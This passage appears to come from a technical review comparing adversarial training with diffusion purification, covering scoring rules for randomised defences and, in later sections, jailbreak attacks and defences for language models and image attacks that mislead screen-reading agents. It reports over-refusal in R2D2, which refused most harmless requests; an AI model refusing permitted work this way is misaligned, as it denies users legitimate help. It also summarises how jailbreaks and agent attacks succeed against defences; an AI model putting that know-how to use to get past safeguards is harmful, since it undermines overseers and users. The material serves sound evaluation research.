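|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 and ℓ2, limits 12 and 1 | Li and colleagues | Full gradient |
| ℓ2, limit 0.5 | Du and colleagues | Full gradient |
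| Low-frequency changes | Wesego and Rooshenas | Attacked it, with 20 runs per step |
| Patches and diffusion-made changes | Li and colleagues | Ignored it |
| Frequency strength and phase | Amerehi and Healy | Ignored it |
| Spatial distortion | Nie and colleagues | Adjoint approximation |

Full-gradient tests thus support the purifiers' lead over ℓ∞-trained networks for two pixel norms, though the ℓ1 evidence comes from one team. The size of the lead also depends on the classifier. In Li and colleagues' tests, DiffPure's ℓ∞ score was 42.4% with a WideResNet-28-10 and 25.0% with a vision transformer, a larger difference than most between competing purifiers.

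The most important missing test is a full-gradient version of the spatial distortion attack. DiffPure's most striking win in 2022 was against spatial distortion, and neither full-gradient study repeated the test. The attack shifts pixels, which moves edges and shapes without adding anything that looks like noise, so there is little reason to expect a denoiser to undo it. Testing with full gradients could remove much of DiffPure's lead.

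## Scoring defences that give random answers

Most purifiers draw fresh noise on every run, so an attacked image may fool a purifier on one run but not the next. An adversarially trained network gives the same answer each time it sees the same image. The number of runs an evaluator chooses to count can therefore change a purifier's score by tens of points, but it doesn't affect the trained network's score.

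### Three rules

Suppose an attack has produced one altered version of each of $n$ test images. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a single run of the defence classifies altered image $i$ correctly. Papers on purifiers use three rules:

- **One run per image.** The score is the share of images that the defence gets right on a single run.
- **Failure if any run fails.** An image counts as safe only if the defence gets it right in all $N$ runs.
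- **Majority vote.** The defence runs $K$ times and gives the most common answer.

For independent runs, the expected scores are

$$\frac1n\sum_i p_i, \qquad \frac1n\sum_i p_i^{\,N}, \qquad \frac1n\sum_i \Pr\big[B(K,p_i) > K/2\big]$$

where $B(K,p_i)$ is the number of correct answers in $K$ runs. The third formula is slightly strict, because with ten classes the right label can win with fewer than half the votes. Some researchers average the classifier's outputs over the runs instead of counting votes, which usually has a similar effect.

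The table shows what the rules do to an image, depending on how often a single run gets it right.

| Chance that one run is right | One run | All of 20 runs right | Majority of 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 82% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | almost 0% | 90% |
| 40% | 40% | almost 0% | 6% |

So if a run fails one time in ten, the same defence on the same attacked image scores 90%, 12% or nearly 100%.

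A one-run score also doesn't show how failures are spread across images. One purifier might get the same 45% of attacked images right on every run, while another has a 45% chance of getting each image right on any run. Both score about 45% on one run. If an image counts as wrong when any of 20 runs fails, the first still scores 45% and the second practically zero. If a majority vote over 50 runs decides each image, the second scores about 20%. For an adversarially trained network, every $p_i$ is 0 or 1, so all three rules give the same score.

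### Which rule fits which system

The one-run rule fits an attacker who gets a single try. The second rule applies if the system purifies each input once and the attacker can keep resubmitting the same picture, because the defence then only has to fail once for the attack to succeed. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues call this the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023), a term from research on children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker only needs to see whether each try worked.

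The number of tries an attacker gets depends on the service. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu note that a login system may block the user after about ten attempts, while spam and phishing filters often keep no record of earlier tries.

The majority rule fits only a system that actually votes. On a data-centre graphics card, Kassis and colleagues needed 5.3 seconds to purify one copy of a CIFAR-10 image, 6.5 seconds for ten copies and 26.5 seconds for 128. A vote of ten therefore adds little time, but a vote of 128 would be too slow for many services. Voting also makes retries less useful to an attacker, since most images end up almost always right or almost always wrong. Retries can still help, however. Lucas and colleagues tested a defence that votes over 100 noisy copies of each picture, and a persistent attacker did better against it than against a version that used the same noise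 every time.

### How many runs a stable score needs

Du and colleagues treat a purifier's true answer as the one it would give after averaging the classifier's outputs over infinitely many runs, and they approximate this with 50 runs. To see how much the number of runs matters, they ran three trials of their full-gradient attack on DiffPure, using the same 60 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent.

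| Runs per image | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.33 | 56.67 | 58.33 | 5.36 |
| 30 | 55.00 | 58.33 | 60.00 | 2.55 |
| 50 | 55.00 | 56.67 | 58.33 | 1.67 |

The best and worst trials differed by six images with one run per image and by two with 50 runs, though three trials give only a rough idea of the spread. Clean accuracy also became more stable, ranging from 88.33% to 90.00% with one run but staying at 90.00% in all three trials with 30 or 50 runs.

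Du and colleagues save the attacked images and score them afterwards, so extra runs don't have to lengthen the attack. For their energy-based purifier, this took 27 seconds per image, compared with 13 minutes for a standard evaluation. Anyone who saves the images can also score them again under a different rule.

Du and colleagues did this with Kang and colleagues' DiffAttack. The usual definition of robust accuracy doesn't specify how many runs to use or which of the images produced during an attack to score. The table compares the new scores with the published scores and the scores under Du and colleagues' own attack.

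| Purifier | Attack | As first published | One run | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | DiffAttack | 46.88 | 55.49 | 61.57 |
| | Du and colleagues | | 45.69 | 42.75 |
| Discrete diffusion model | DiffAttack | 54.69 | 64.70 | 67.65 |
| | Du and colleagues | | 40.20 | 35.29 |

Going from one run to 50 raises robust accuracy under DiffAttack and lowers it under Du and colleagues' attack. Averaging scores each image by its usual result. Many of DiffAttack's successes were apparently lucky runs on images that the purifier usually gets right, so they disappear with averaging. Du and colleagues' attack produced more images that the purifier gets wrong most of the time. On DiffPure, the gap between the attacks is about 10 points with one run and 19 with 50, so a single run would have understated how much weaker DiffAttack is.

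### Stopping at the first failure

Du and colleagues warn that an evaluator can overstate an attack by counting it as successful the first time the defence fails. Suppose the attack takes 100 steps, the evaluator runs the defence once after each step, and each run has a 10% chance of failing. The chance that the defence holds in all 100 runs is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. The evaluator will almost certainly count the image as broken, even though the altered version that caused the failure fools the defence only 10% of the time.

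The image saved at the first failure also tends to be a poor adversarial example. In an attack that Du and colleagues plotted for one image, the classifier's loss was much lower at the first failure than at later steps, and it levelled off only after about 20 steps. An attack that continues after its first chance success can find a change that fools the classifier reliably.

Stopping early is valid when the attacker can submit every intermediate image to the live system, because that attacker wins at the first failure. But the resulting score belongs under the second rule, with at least as many runs as the attack has steps, and isn't comparable with a one-run score for the final image.

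### The case for a majority vote

Kassis and colleagues criticise one-run scores from the opposite side. A designer who purifies each input once assumes that nearly every run produces an image the classifier labels correctly. Checking one run per image doesn't test that assumption, and the defender can't choose which noise the purifier will draw. They argue that a defence should purify each input several times and take a vote over the classifier's answers, and that researchers should score the result of that vote.

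They tested this on 256 CIFAR-10 images with a WideResNet-70-16 classifier, using AutoAttack with exact gradients and ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255.

| Purifier | Runs | Failure if any run fails | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 1 | 35.16 | 35.16 |
| | 10 | 17.19 | 39.45 |
| | 128 | 17.58 | 47.72 |
| GDMP | 1 | 8.59 | 8.59 |
| | 10 | 7.03 | 16.80 |
| | 128 | 5.47 | 32.81 |

DiffPure's score ranges from 17% to 48% depending on the scoring rule. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which scores 44.0% under AutoAttack, is far ahead of DiffPure under one rule and roughly level with it under another. DiffPure scores well below the best adversarially trained networks under every rule. In the rows for 128 runs, voting helped even against a stronger attack that averaged each gradient over 128 runs instead of ten.

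The first row is hard to interpret. Its two figures, 35.16% and 8.59%, also appear elsewhere in the paper as scores under a stricter rule, where an image fails if any of 20 runs on the final picture fails. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had introduced that rule. Kassis and colleagues also give a one-run score of 48.05% for DiffPure with a smaller classifier, close to Du and colleagues' 45.69%.

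Their attacks stop as soon as they succeed, so the vote scores have a milder form of the early-stopping problem. If a single run fails 40% of the time, a vote of ten runs goes wrong about one time in six, and over 100 steps at least one vote will almost certainly go wrong. A vote of 128 is less likely to go wrong by chance, which may partly explain why the scores rise with the number of runs.

The any-failure scores need a matching clean baseline too. Kassis and colleagues compare DiffPure's 17.19% with a clean accuracy of 89.06%, but they measure clean accuracy with one run per image. Some unaltered images would also fail at least once in ten runs, so part of the 72-point fall comes from the scoring rule rather than the attack.

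Even with a vote, robustness can be very low, depending on the purifier and the attack. MimicDiffusion, a purifier that generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as a guide, had a published score of 92.67%. Using exact gradients, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% with a vote of 128 runs, and 2.73% when a single wrong run counted as a failure. Their low-frequency attack, which has no ℓ∞ limit, reduced DiffPure to between 2.73% and 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote of 128. It also reduced an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 to 0.78%, though the paper doesn't make clear whether DiffPure was in front of that network.

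### The error from small samples

More runs make a score repeatable on the same images, but those images may be unusually easy or hard. In Du and colleagues' 60-image test, DiffPure averaged 56.67% with 50 runs per image. On their main set of 510 images, it scored 41.76% against what appears to be the same attack.

For a score $S$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen images, the 95% interval is roughly

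$$S \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{n}}$$

Li and colleagues measured DiffPure at 45.83% on 512 images. For a score near 45%, a sample of that size gives an interval of 4.3 points either way. Voting doesn't narrow the interval, because each image still counts as right or wrong and the score still depends on which images were sampled.

| Number of images | Example | 95% interval at a score of 45% |
|---|---|---|
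| 10,000 | RobustBench | ±1.0 |
| 1,000 | | ±3.1 |
| 512 | Li and colleagues | ±4.3 |
| 256 | Kassis and colleagues | ±6.1 |
| 100 | Du and colleagues, on ImageNet | ±9.8 |
| 64 | Wesego and Rooshenas, low-frequency attack | ±12.2 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval requires four times as many images, which is difficult because strong attacks on purifiers are slow. Du and colleagues' attack on DiffPure took nine days for 510 images. At that rate, the full CIFAR-10 test set would take almost six months.

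Many claimed improvements are smaller than the sampling error. Under ℓ∞ changes, ADBM scores 47.7% and DiffPure 42.2%, a difference of 5.5 points. If the two scores came from separate samples of 512 images, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 6.1 points either way, so ADBM's lead could be due to chance.

Testing both defences on the same images helps, because an image that both get right or both get wrong is no evidence of which is better. On 512 images, a lead of 5.5 points is 28 images. If the defences disagree on only 80 images, the interval for the difference shrinks to about ±3.4 points and the lead is convincing. If they disagree on 240, the interval is about ±5.9 points, which is too wide for the lead to be convincing. Random runs add disagreements, which is a good reason to use many runs per image when comparing two purifiers. Readers could check whether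 a lead is convincing if papers published the result for each image.

### Purifiers without randomness

A designer can avoid the choice between scoring rules by making the purifier deterministic. An attacker then gains nothing by resubmitting a picture, and computing a gradient takes one run instead of 20. Lucas and colleagues recommend this for defences in general, and ask designers who use randomness to also test a deterministic version.

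They also argue that randomness adds little robustness, but their evidence on DiffPure is weak. DiffPure scored 67% with the noise fixed and 88% with random noise, and alternating between only three noise patterns restored the full 88%. But 88% is about DiffPure's accuracy on clean images, so the attack was hardly working. Under stronger attacks, fixing the noise can greatly lower a purifier's score. When Liu and colleagues attacked two diffusion-based purifiers using noise that the attacker knew in advance, the purifiers scored 16.8% and 4.98%. An attacker who knows the noise can fit the change in the image to it, whereas fresh noise forces the attacker to find a change that works across noise patterns. A deterministic purifier therefore probably has to be designed that way from the start.

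Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, attempt this. Their purifier uses a score network $s$, which estimates the direction that makes a noisy picture more probable. From this, one can get the network's guess at the noise in the picture, and the average error of that guess is

$$R(x;\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\big\|\,z+\sigma\, s(x+\sigma z;\sigma)\big\|_2^2$$

where $z$ is Gaussian noise and $\sigma$ its strength. The error tends to be small for pictures that resemble the training data. PurSAMERE searches near the input for a picture with a small $R$, while requiring $R$ to stay small in the surroundings of that picture too:

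$$\min_{\|x-x_{\mathrm{adv}}\|_2\le\rho}\;\;\max_{\|e\|_2\le 1.5}\; R(x+e;\sigma)$$

The inner maximum keeps the search away from narrow dips in $R$, which may only be errors of the network. The search takes 232 steps as $\sigma$ falls from 50 to 0.01. Each step estimates $R$ from four fixed noise samples, which the attacker is assumed to know. Hoang and colleagues also train the classifier on purified pictures.

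The search radius $\rho$ trades clean accuracy for robustness. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under 20 attack steps with the usual ℓ∞ limit:

| Search radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.18 | 48.17 |
| 2.5 | 88.45 | 63.35 |
| 3 | 85.68 | 69.08 |

With 200 steps on 1,000 images, the version of PurSAMERE with radius 3 scored 67.9% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, 66.9% under ℓ1 changes of up to 12, and 63.9% under ℓ2 changes of up to 1. If these figures held up, PurSAMERE would be about 20 points ahead of ADBM under ℓ∞ and close to good adversarially trained networks. It would also do far better than ℓ∞-trained networks under ℓ1 and ℓ2.

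But Hoang and colleagues computed all these scores with BPDA, treating the purifier as the identity function when computing the gradient. Taking 200 steps instead of 20 doesn't correct a gradient that points the wrong way. On the three purifiers that Du and colleagues tested under ℓ∞ with one run per image, BPDA gave scores 29 to 37 points higher than the full gradient. If PurSAMERE's score were too high by the same amount, its true score would be between about 31% and 39%. It could also be well above or below that range, since the purifiers differ so much.

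The comparison with other purifiers is uneven for the same reason. Hoang and colleagues copied the scores for ADBM and DiffPure from Li and colleagues and labelled them as BPDA results, but Li and colleagues had used full gradients. PurSAMERE therefore faced a much weaker attack than the purifiers it appears to beat. Testing with known noise does rule out luck with the noise, but the resulting score, like that from any attack, is an upper bound on robust accuracy, not the reliable lower bound that Hoang and colleagues claim.

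They used BPDA because the repeated optimisation and the projections make PurSAMERE hard to differentiate. A full-gradient attack still looks feasible, and it wouldn't have to average over runs. Du and colleagues computed exact gradients through 1,500 purification steps, while PurSAMERE has 232. However, each PurSAMERE step involves two gradient calculations, so the attacker would need second derivatives.

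If a defence is deterministic, evaluators can also check an attack without gradients. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six random directions and try a grid of changes along them. If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses in the same small region, the gradients are misleading. On Xiao and colleagues' network, which keeps only the largest values in each layer, a single run of PGD found 63% of the images that any method showed to be vulnerable, while the grid found 95%. On an undefended network, PGD found 92% in one run and all of them with ten restarts. The same check would work on PurSAMERE without the purifier's derivative.

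## The same comparison for language models and visual agents

Attackers have more to gain from attacking agents that read and act on web pages, or language models meant to refuse dangerous requests, than from attacking a classifier of small photographs. Defences for these agents and models can also be built in during training or added at test time, and their published scores raise the same doubts about seen attacks and weak attacks.

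### Agents that read screens

A visual agent passes a screenshot to a vision-language model (a network that takes in pictures and text) and acts on the answer. Anyone who supplies a picture for the page can tamper with that picture. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) put diffusion purifiers in front of an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B and gave the agent two tasks.

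In the first task, the agent sees a web-shop page of 960 by 540 pixels and picks the requested product from five. The attacker alters the photo of one wrong product so that the agent picks it, changing each pixel value by up to 64 levels. This is eight times the usual ℓ∞ limit and plainly visible, though people could still recognise the products. In the second task, TextVQA, the agent answers questions about text in photographs, and the attacker can change each pixel value by up to the usual 8 levels.

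Existing purifiers shrink the input to the 256 by 256 pixels their diffusion model expects. On TextVQA, this lowered clean accuracy with the purifier Divide-and-Conquer by 35.7 points, because small lettering becomes illegible. When Lin, Guo and colleagues cut each picture into overlapping tiles and purified them at full resolution, accuracy dropped by 4.0 points. Part of that improvement came from a vote over 20 runs. Averaging the scores of four separate runs instead gave a drop of 10.8 points.

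The table covers the web shop. "Unaware" attackers know the agent's model but not the defence, while "aware" attackers also optimise their attacks through the defence.

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, aware attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four denoising steps | 3.0 | 87.5 | 57.5 |
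| The same, with more background noise | 5.3 | 89.2 | 80.8 |
| One fixed noise level | 4.0 | 85.0 | 50.8 |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 25.0 | 10.0 |

(The attacks covered 60 pages, except for SSNI and DiffCAP, which faced 20.)

Divide-and-Conquer adds extra noise where the model's attention is highest, SSNI estimates a noise level for each input, and DiffCAP stops adding noise once the model's internal representation of the picture stabilizes. None of these refinements helped much. Removing the attention mask from Divide-and-Conquer changed its accuracy against attackers unaware of the defense by only 3.3 points, which is within the margin of error. On the full 60 pages, a fixed noise level that reduced clean performance as much as SSNI did scored 75.0%, compared with 56.7% for SSNI. SSNI's estimator doesn't distinguish a smooth, visible change from ordinary content, so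 SSNI adds too little noise.

Attackers who knew the defence gained 30 points against Divide-and-Conquer and 34 against the purifier with a fixed noise level. Their attack used exact gradients through every denoising step, as the best tests of DiffPure do, but ran for only 60 attack steps and averaged two noise draws at each. Lin, Guo and colleagues therefore checked whether it had converged by extending it to 180 steps and adding a restart on 20 pages. Divide-and-Conquer fell only from 97.5% to 95.0%, but the fixed-noise purifier fell from 95.0% to 80.0%, so the shorter attack had not converged against it. Averaging eight draws instead of two made almost no further difference.

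Both purifiers started this check at least 40 points above their main-test scores, which suggests that the check used a narrower attack or easier pages. We therefore can't use it to estimate how far the main scores would fall. The check also left out the version with more background noise, whose 80.8% is the best result against an aware attacker.

The study also includes an attack that wasn't prepared for the defence used against it. On TextVQA, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against perturbations prepared to survive qualities from 60 to 95. Adding one perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy to 57.1%.

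These results are decent evidence for preferring diffusion purifiers to simple image compression, at least for single decisions on a page. Lin, Guo and colleagues didn't test an adversarially trained agent, so we can't use the results to compare purification with adversarial training.

### Defences for language models

An attack on a language model, usually called a jailbreak, is a prompt that gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. *SoK* (2025), a review of protective filters, sorts jailbreaks into manual, optimisation-based, generation-based, implicit and multi-turn attacks. Researchers report the attack success rate, where lower is better.

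Adversarial training carries over with some changes. Write $x$ for a harmful request, $\hat x$ for an attacked version of it, $\hat y$ for a harmful answer and $y_s$ for a safe one. A common training loss, as *MixAT* (2025) sets it out, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(\hat y\mid\hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y_s\mid\hat x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log P_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where the last average runs over ordinary requests and their normal answers. Lowering the loss makes the harmful answer less likely and the safe answer more likely, while the last term keeps the model useful.

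Finding $\hat x$ takes the most computation. Searching over real text is slow, so some designers instead use projected gradient descent, much as Mądry and colleagues did with pixels, to alter the embeddings (the vectors that stand for the words of the prompt) or the activations of later layers. The altered vectors usually match no text that anyone could type, so robustness to them may not carry over to real prompts.

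Test-time defences do not change the model's weights. Some use a language model to reword the prompt before it reaches the protected model, some alter the prompt at random, and some filter out suspicious prompts. Others add a safety reminder or a piece of text optimised for defence to every prompt. Rewording is the most similar to image purification, since it tries to remove the attack and keep the content.

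The complaint about seen attacks also arises for language models. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) warns that training a model on human preferences may fail on unseen jailbreaks. But test-time defences can have the same problem, because a filter fitted to known attacks has seen them just as an adversarially trained model has. In *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025), some lightweight trained filters generalised poorly to prompts unlike their training data.

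### R2D2, strong against its own attack

In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 language models and trained their own model, R2D2. They wanted to train it against a gradient-based attack, but computing one attacked prompt took 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics card, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts throughout training. At each of 500 updates, they drew eight prompts from the pool, improved them with five more attack steps against the current model, and trained on the result. Every 50 updates, they replaced a fifth of the pool. Training took 16 hours on eight cards.

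The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Zephyr 7B is the natural baseline for R2D2, and Llama 2 7B Chat has conventional safety training. The last two columns come from *MixAT*, which retested R2D2 a year later.

| Attack | Llama 2 | Zephyr | R2D2 | Zephyr, retest | R2D2, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based (used to train R2D2) | 32.5 | 69.5 | 5.5 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Iterative, first method | 9.3 | 58.8 | 48.0 | 97.5 | 7.5 |
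| Iterative, second method | 9.3 | 66.5 | 60.8 | 85.0 | 15.0 |
| Rewording | 2.7 | 32.9 | 24.3 | 87.5 | 65.0 |
| Human-written | 0.8 | 66.0 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 45.0 |

In the original test, R2D2 cut the success rate of its training attack from 69.5% to 5.5%, the best result of any model tested. It also did better than Zephyr against every other attack, but only by 6 to 11 percentage points against the two iterative methods. Mazeika and colleagues attribute these smaller gains to how little the two methods resemble the training attack, and suggest training on several different attacks.

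Across all the text attacks in the benchmark, the highest success rate is 60.8% against R2D2 and 32.5% against Llama 2. Yet R2D2 looks far more robust than Llama 2 if one tests only with the gradient-based attack.

The retest supports the general point but shows different weaknesses in R2D2. Iterative attacks had nearly always beaten R2D2 when they beat Zephyr, but in the retest they rarely worked on R2D2, while rewording and human-written prompts worked much more often than before. The rates for Zephyr also changed a lot, so the two papers evidently ran or scored the attacks differently. The retest's rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 requests and a standard error of up to 8 points, too small to explain a change from 60.8% to 15.0%.

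*MixAT* also counts a request as broken if any of its attacks succeeds, which is how AutoAttack scores an image. By this measure, R2D2's rate was 77.5%. A second model, trained on rewordings instead of the gradient-based attack, showed the opposite pattern. Rewording succeeded on 2.5% of requests and the gradient-based attack on 55.0%, but the combined rate was also 77.5%. Each model blocked nearly all attacks of the kind it trained on, yet an attacker who could also try the others succeeded equally often against both.

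*MixAT*'s own method uses both together, altering the embeddings of reworded prompts. This lowered the combined rate on Zephyr to 15.0%. Adding the gradient-based attack to training lowered it further, to 7.5%, but took eight times the computation.

R2D2 also had a drawback that the first tests did not reveal. Mazeika and colleagues found only a small loss in conversational ability, with a score of 6.0 against 6.5 for a comparable model. In the retest, however, R2D2 scored 30.0% on a set of harmless requests, while Zephyr scored 100%. A model can easily resist attacks by refusing nearly everything, so its success rate against attacks means little without a score for over-refusal.

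### Both kinds of defence under one protocol

*MixAT* tested training-time defences and test-time prefixes on the same model, Llama 3 8B, with the same seven attacks. Each prefix is fixed text, optimised in advance, that the defender puts before every prompt. The last column shows the score on XSTest, a set of safe requests that look dangerous; higher is better.

| Defence | Gradient-based | Iterative | Human-written | Any attack | XSTest |
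|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 67.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 98.0 |
| Training on altered embeddings | 7.5 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 |
| Training on altered activations, released model | 0.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 40.0 | 63.6 |
| The same, retrained | 17.5 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 84.4 |
| Prefix RPO | 60.0 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| Prefix PAT, released version | 27.5 | 30.0 | 60.0 | 72.5 | 72.0 |

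(Attack success rates in per cent, except for XSTest. The "Iterative" column uses the first method from the previous table.)

Training on altered activations performed best, although the released and retrained versions of the method differ by 27.5 points, as much as most of the gaps between methods. The released version also refused far more safe requests, so the two seem to be different compromises between safety and usefulness. RPO hardly affected safe requests, but at least one attack succeeded on every test request. Training on altered embeddings stopped nearly all the human-written prompts but did nothing against the iterative ones, which again shows why a single attack is a poor test.

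On this evidence, training-time defences do modestly better than prefixes. The evidence is of little use for judging rewording or random alteration, which are harder to attack because the attacker has to get through a second model or a random step. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader framework, with 29 defences of both kinds, 19 attacks and 342 harmful prompts in 12 categories of risk. That breadth helps test defences against unseen attacks, but it doesn't replace an attack aimed at the particular defence.

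*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) gives early figures for rewording, based on 20 attack prompts on each of two models. Rewording cut the attack success rate from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B, but the rate rose from 50% to 60% on Mistral 7B, a difference of two prompts. A simple safety reminder produced the same fall on Llama and cut the rate from 50% to 10% on Mistral. But the prompts came from a fixed list and were not adapted to the defence, so these results apply only to an attacker who is unaware of it. Simple image compression also looked useful on the web-shop pages until the attacker knew about it.

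### No agreed limit on the change

Researchers who test image classifiers can agree on Δ, the set of allowed perturbations, but there is no accepted measure of how far a text prompt may move from the original request. *MixAT* lists several sets that different papers use: all rewordings of a request, all strings of a certain length added to it, or all embeddings within a distance ε of the original. Only the last has a size limit like those for images, but most of the embeddings in it don't correspond to real text.

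The threat model for a language model is therefore often a list of attack methods, which makes the four senses of "seen" hard to tell apart. If a rewording attack beats R2D2 where a gradient-based attack fails, we can't tell whether it searched the same set of inputs more effectively or searched a different set. The result of comparing a training-time defence with a test-time one then depends heavily on who chose the list.

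### Judges that make mistakes

An image classifier's answer either matches the label or doesn't, but with a language model, an automatic judge usually decides whether a long answer is harmful. Chen, Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the answer breaks the safety policy and also addresses the request, so judging it takes some understanding of both.

Niloy and Rahaman show that the choice of judge can distort a comparison between models. Their first judge looked for standard refusal phrases and counted most other answers as successful attacks. It gave success rates of 16.8% for Llama 3 8B and 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, which made the newer version appear much easier to attack. A second judge, a language model that read the answers, gave 17.2% and 18.4%. Much of the gap arose because the first judge's list contained only straight apostrophes, and 49 of the 102 Llama 3.1 answers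 it counted as successful attacks were refusals written with curly ones.

The second judge may also be wrong, since nobody has properly checked it against human labels. It rated 62.3% of the answers to disguised requests as at least partly harmful, but only 7.1% as fully harmful. The choice of whether to count partial harm changes the measured rate of harmful answers here more than most defences do.

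Mazeika and colleagues found that the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model generates could change attack success rates by up to 30 points under older phrase-matching judges. They fixed the length at 512 tokens and trained their own judge. They also tested judges on harmless text and on answers that begin with a refusal and then comply. Many of the judges used in earlier work failed these tests.

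For images, measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on true robust accuracy, but the judge's errors remove that guarantee. A judge that misclassifies refusals as harmful answers makes a model look less robust than it is, and one that misses harmful answers makes it look more robust. Taking the lowest robustness score from several tests, which is sensible for images, would partly select for the judge's errors.

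### Human attackers

People can also find attacks that every algorithm in the test suite would miss. In *MixAT*'s test on undefended Llama 3 8B, human-written prompts succeeded on 82.5% of requests and the best automated attack on 67.5%. Against the RPO prefix, human-written prompts succeeded on every request and the best automated attack on 60.0%.

Human-written prompts don't always succeed more often than automated attacks. Against the model trained on altered embeddings, they succeeded 5.0% of the time, compared with 70.0% for an automated attack. On average over the models in HarmBench, they succeeded 27.3% of the time, about half the rate of the gradient-based attack.

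But these human-written prompts are fixed collections, and they test a defence less severely than a person attacking a live system, who can read each refusal and try something else. A low attack success rate on an old collection is therefore only weak evidence that a defence will work against people. The difference may be larger for a test-time defence, because the prompts may well be older than the defence, in which case their writers couldn't have aimed at it.

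## How to choose an attack suite for both defences

The winner of a comparison can depend entirely on which attacks an evaluator runs and how the evaluator combines the results. Suppose two defences face three attacks on ten test images, and both classify all ten correctly before any attack. Attacks A and B stay within the declared threat model. Attack C makes a type of change that neither defence's designers used in development.

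| Defence | A breaks | B breaks | Score under A | Score under B | Worst case of A and B | Score under C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Images 1–3 | Images 3–4 | 70% | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Purifier | Images 1–2 | Images 1–6 | 80% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

The worst case counts an image as safe only if it survives every attack in the set. For a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$, where $a(x_i)$ is the altered version of image $x_i$ that attack $a$ produces, the score is

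$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\;\mathbf{1}\big[F(a(x_i))=y_i\big]$$

The trained model's worst-case score is lower than its score under either attack because attack A fails on image 4 and attack B fails on images 1 and 2.

If the evaluator runs only A, the purifier wins by 80% to 70%. That ranking is wrong for the declared threat model, because an attacker could also use B. In the worst case, the trained model wins by 60% to 40%. Under C, the purifier wins by 50% to 20%, which doesn't contradict the worst-case result because C belongs to a different threat model.

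An average over attacks hides these differences. Both defences average 56.7% over the three attacks, although they differ by 40 points under B and 30 under C. An average also depends on how many similar attacks the evaluator includes. Over A and B alone, the trained model leads by 75% to 60%. Adding four near-copies of A to that pair puts the purifier ahead by 73.3% to 71.7%, although the copies break no new images and so leave the worst case unchanged. Carlini and colleagues warn against padding a suite in this way, and give the example of PGD and an older iterative attack that differs from it only in the starting point.

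If an attacker can use A, B and C, the trained model scores at most 20% and the purifier at most 40%. The exact figures depend on which images C breaks.

If the purifier is random, a single failed run may be due to chance. The evaluator should therefore use many runs to find the most damaging version of each image, then score that version again with fresh noise.

### Step 1: state the threat model and what each defence was built on

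The evaluator first writes down the type and size of change the attacker can make, what the attacker knows, and what the designers used in development. For an adversarially trained model, the last of these means the norm, the size limit, the attack algorithm and any extra images. For a purifier, it means the generative model's training images, any attacks used in training, and the attacks and images used to choose settings such as the noise level.

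This record shows which tests repeat something from development. In 2020, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, by Dong, Fu and colleagues, listed the intended threat for each of 16 defences. One CIFAR-10 network, built to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 2 levels, scored 34.3% when they attacked it with changes of up to 8. The score is useful, but it doesn't refute the designers' claim. Carlini and colleagues likewise say that an attack breaks a defence only if it stays within the limits declared for that defence.

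The recommended tests for a claim of general robustness also include rotations, common corruptions and random noise. A purifier whose designers say it makes no assumptions about the attack should therefore face a wider range of tests than a model whose designers claim only ℓ∞ robustness.

### Step 2: use the strongest attack for each defence

No single attack is strongest against both defences. A deterministic adversarially trained model should be tested with AutoAttack, and a randomised purifier with PGD using full gradients and EOT. Lee and Kim found that the ranking reversed when they switched between AutoAttack and PGD, so using one attack for both defences can determine which appears more robust.

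The problem persists in *AMRM-Pure*, a purification paper from July 2026. It compares purifiers under PGD with 200 steps and 20 averaged gradients, and its best purifier scores 62.13% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ changes. But when it compares purification with adversarial training, it uses AutoAttack on both. A fairer comparison would use the purifier's PGD score and the adversarially trained models' AutoAttack scores, provided that the PGD gradients were exact.

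These pairings are only a starting point. Running PGD on a trained model takes little compute, and AutoAttack sometimes succeeds on images where PGD fails. An evaluator with enough compute should therefore run both attacks on both defences, and count an image as correct only if the defence classifies it correctly under both.

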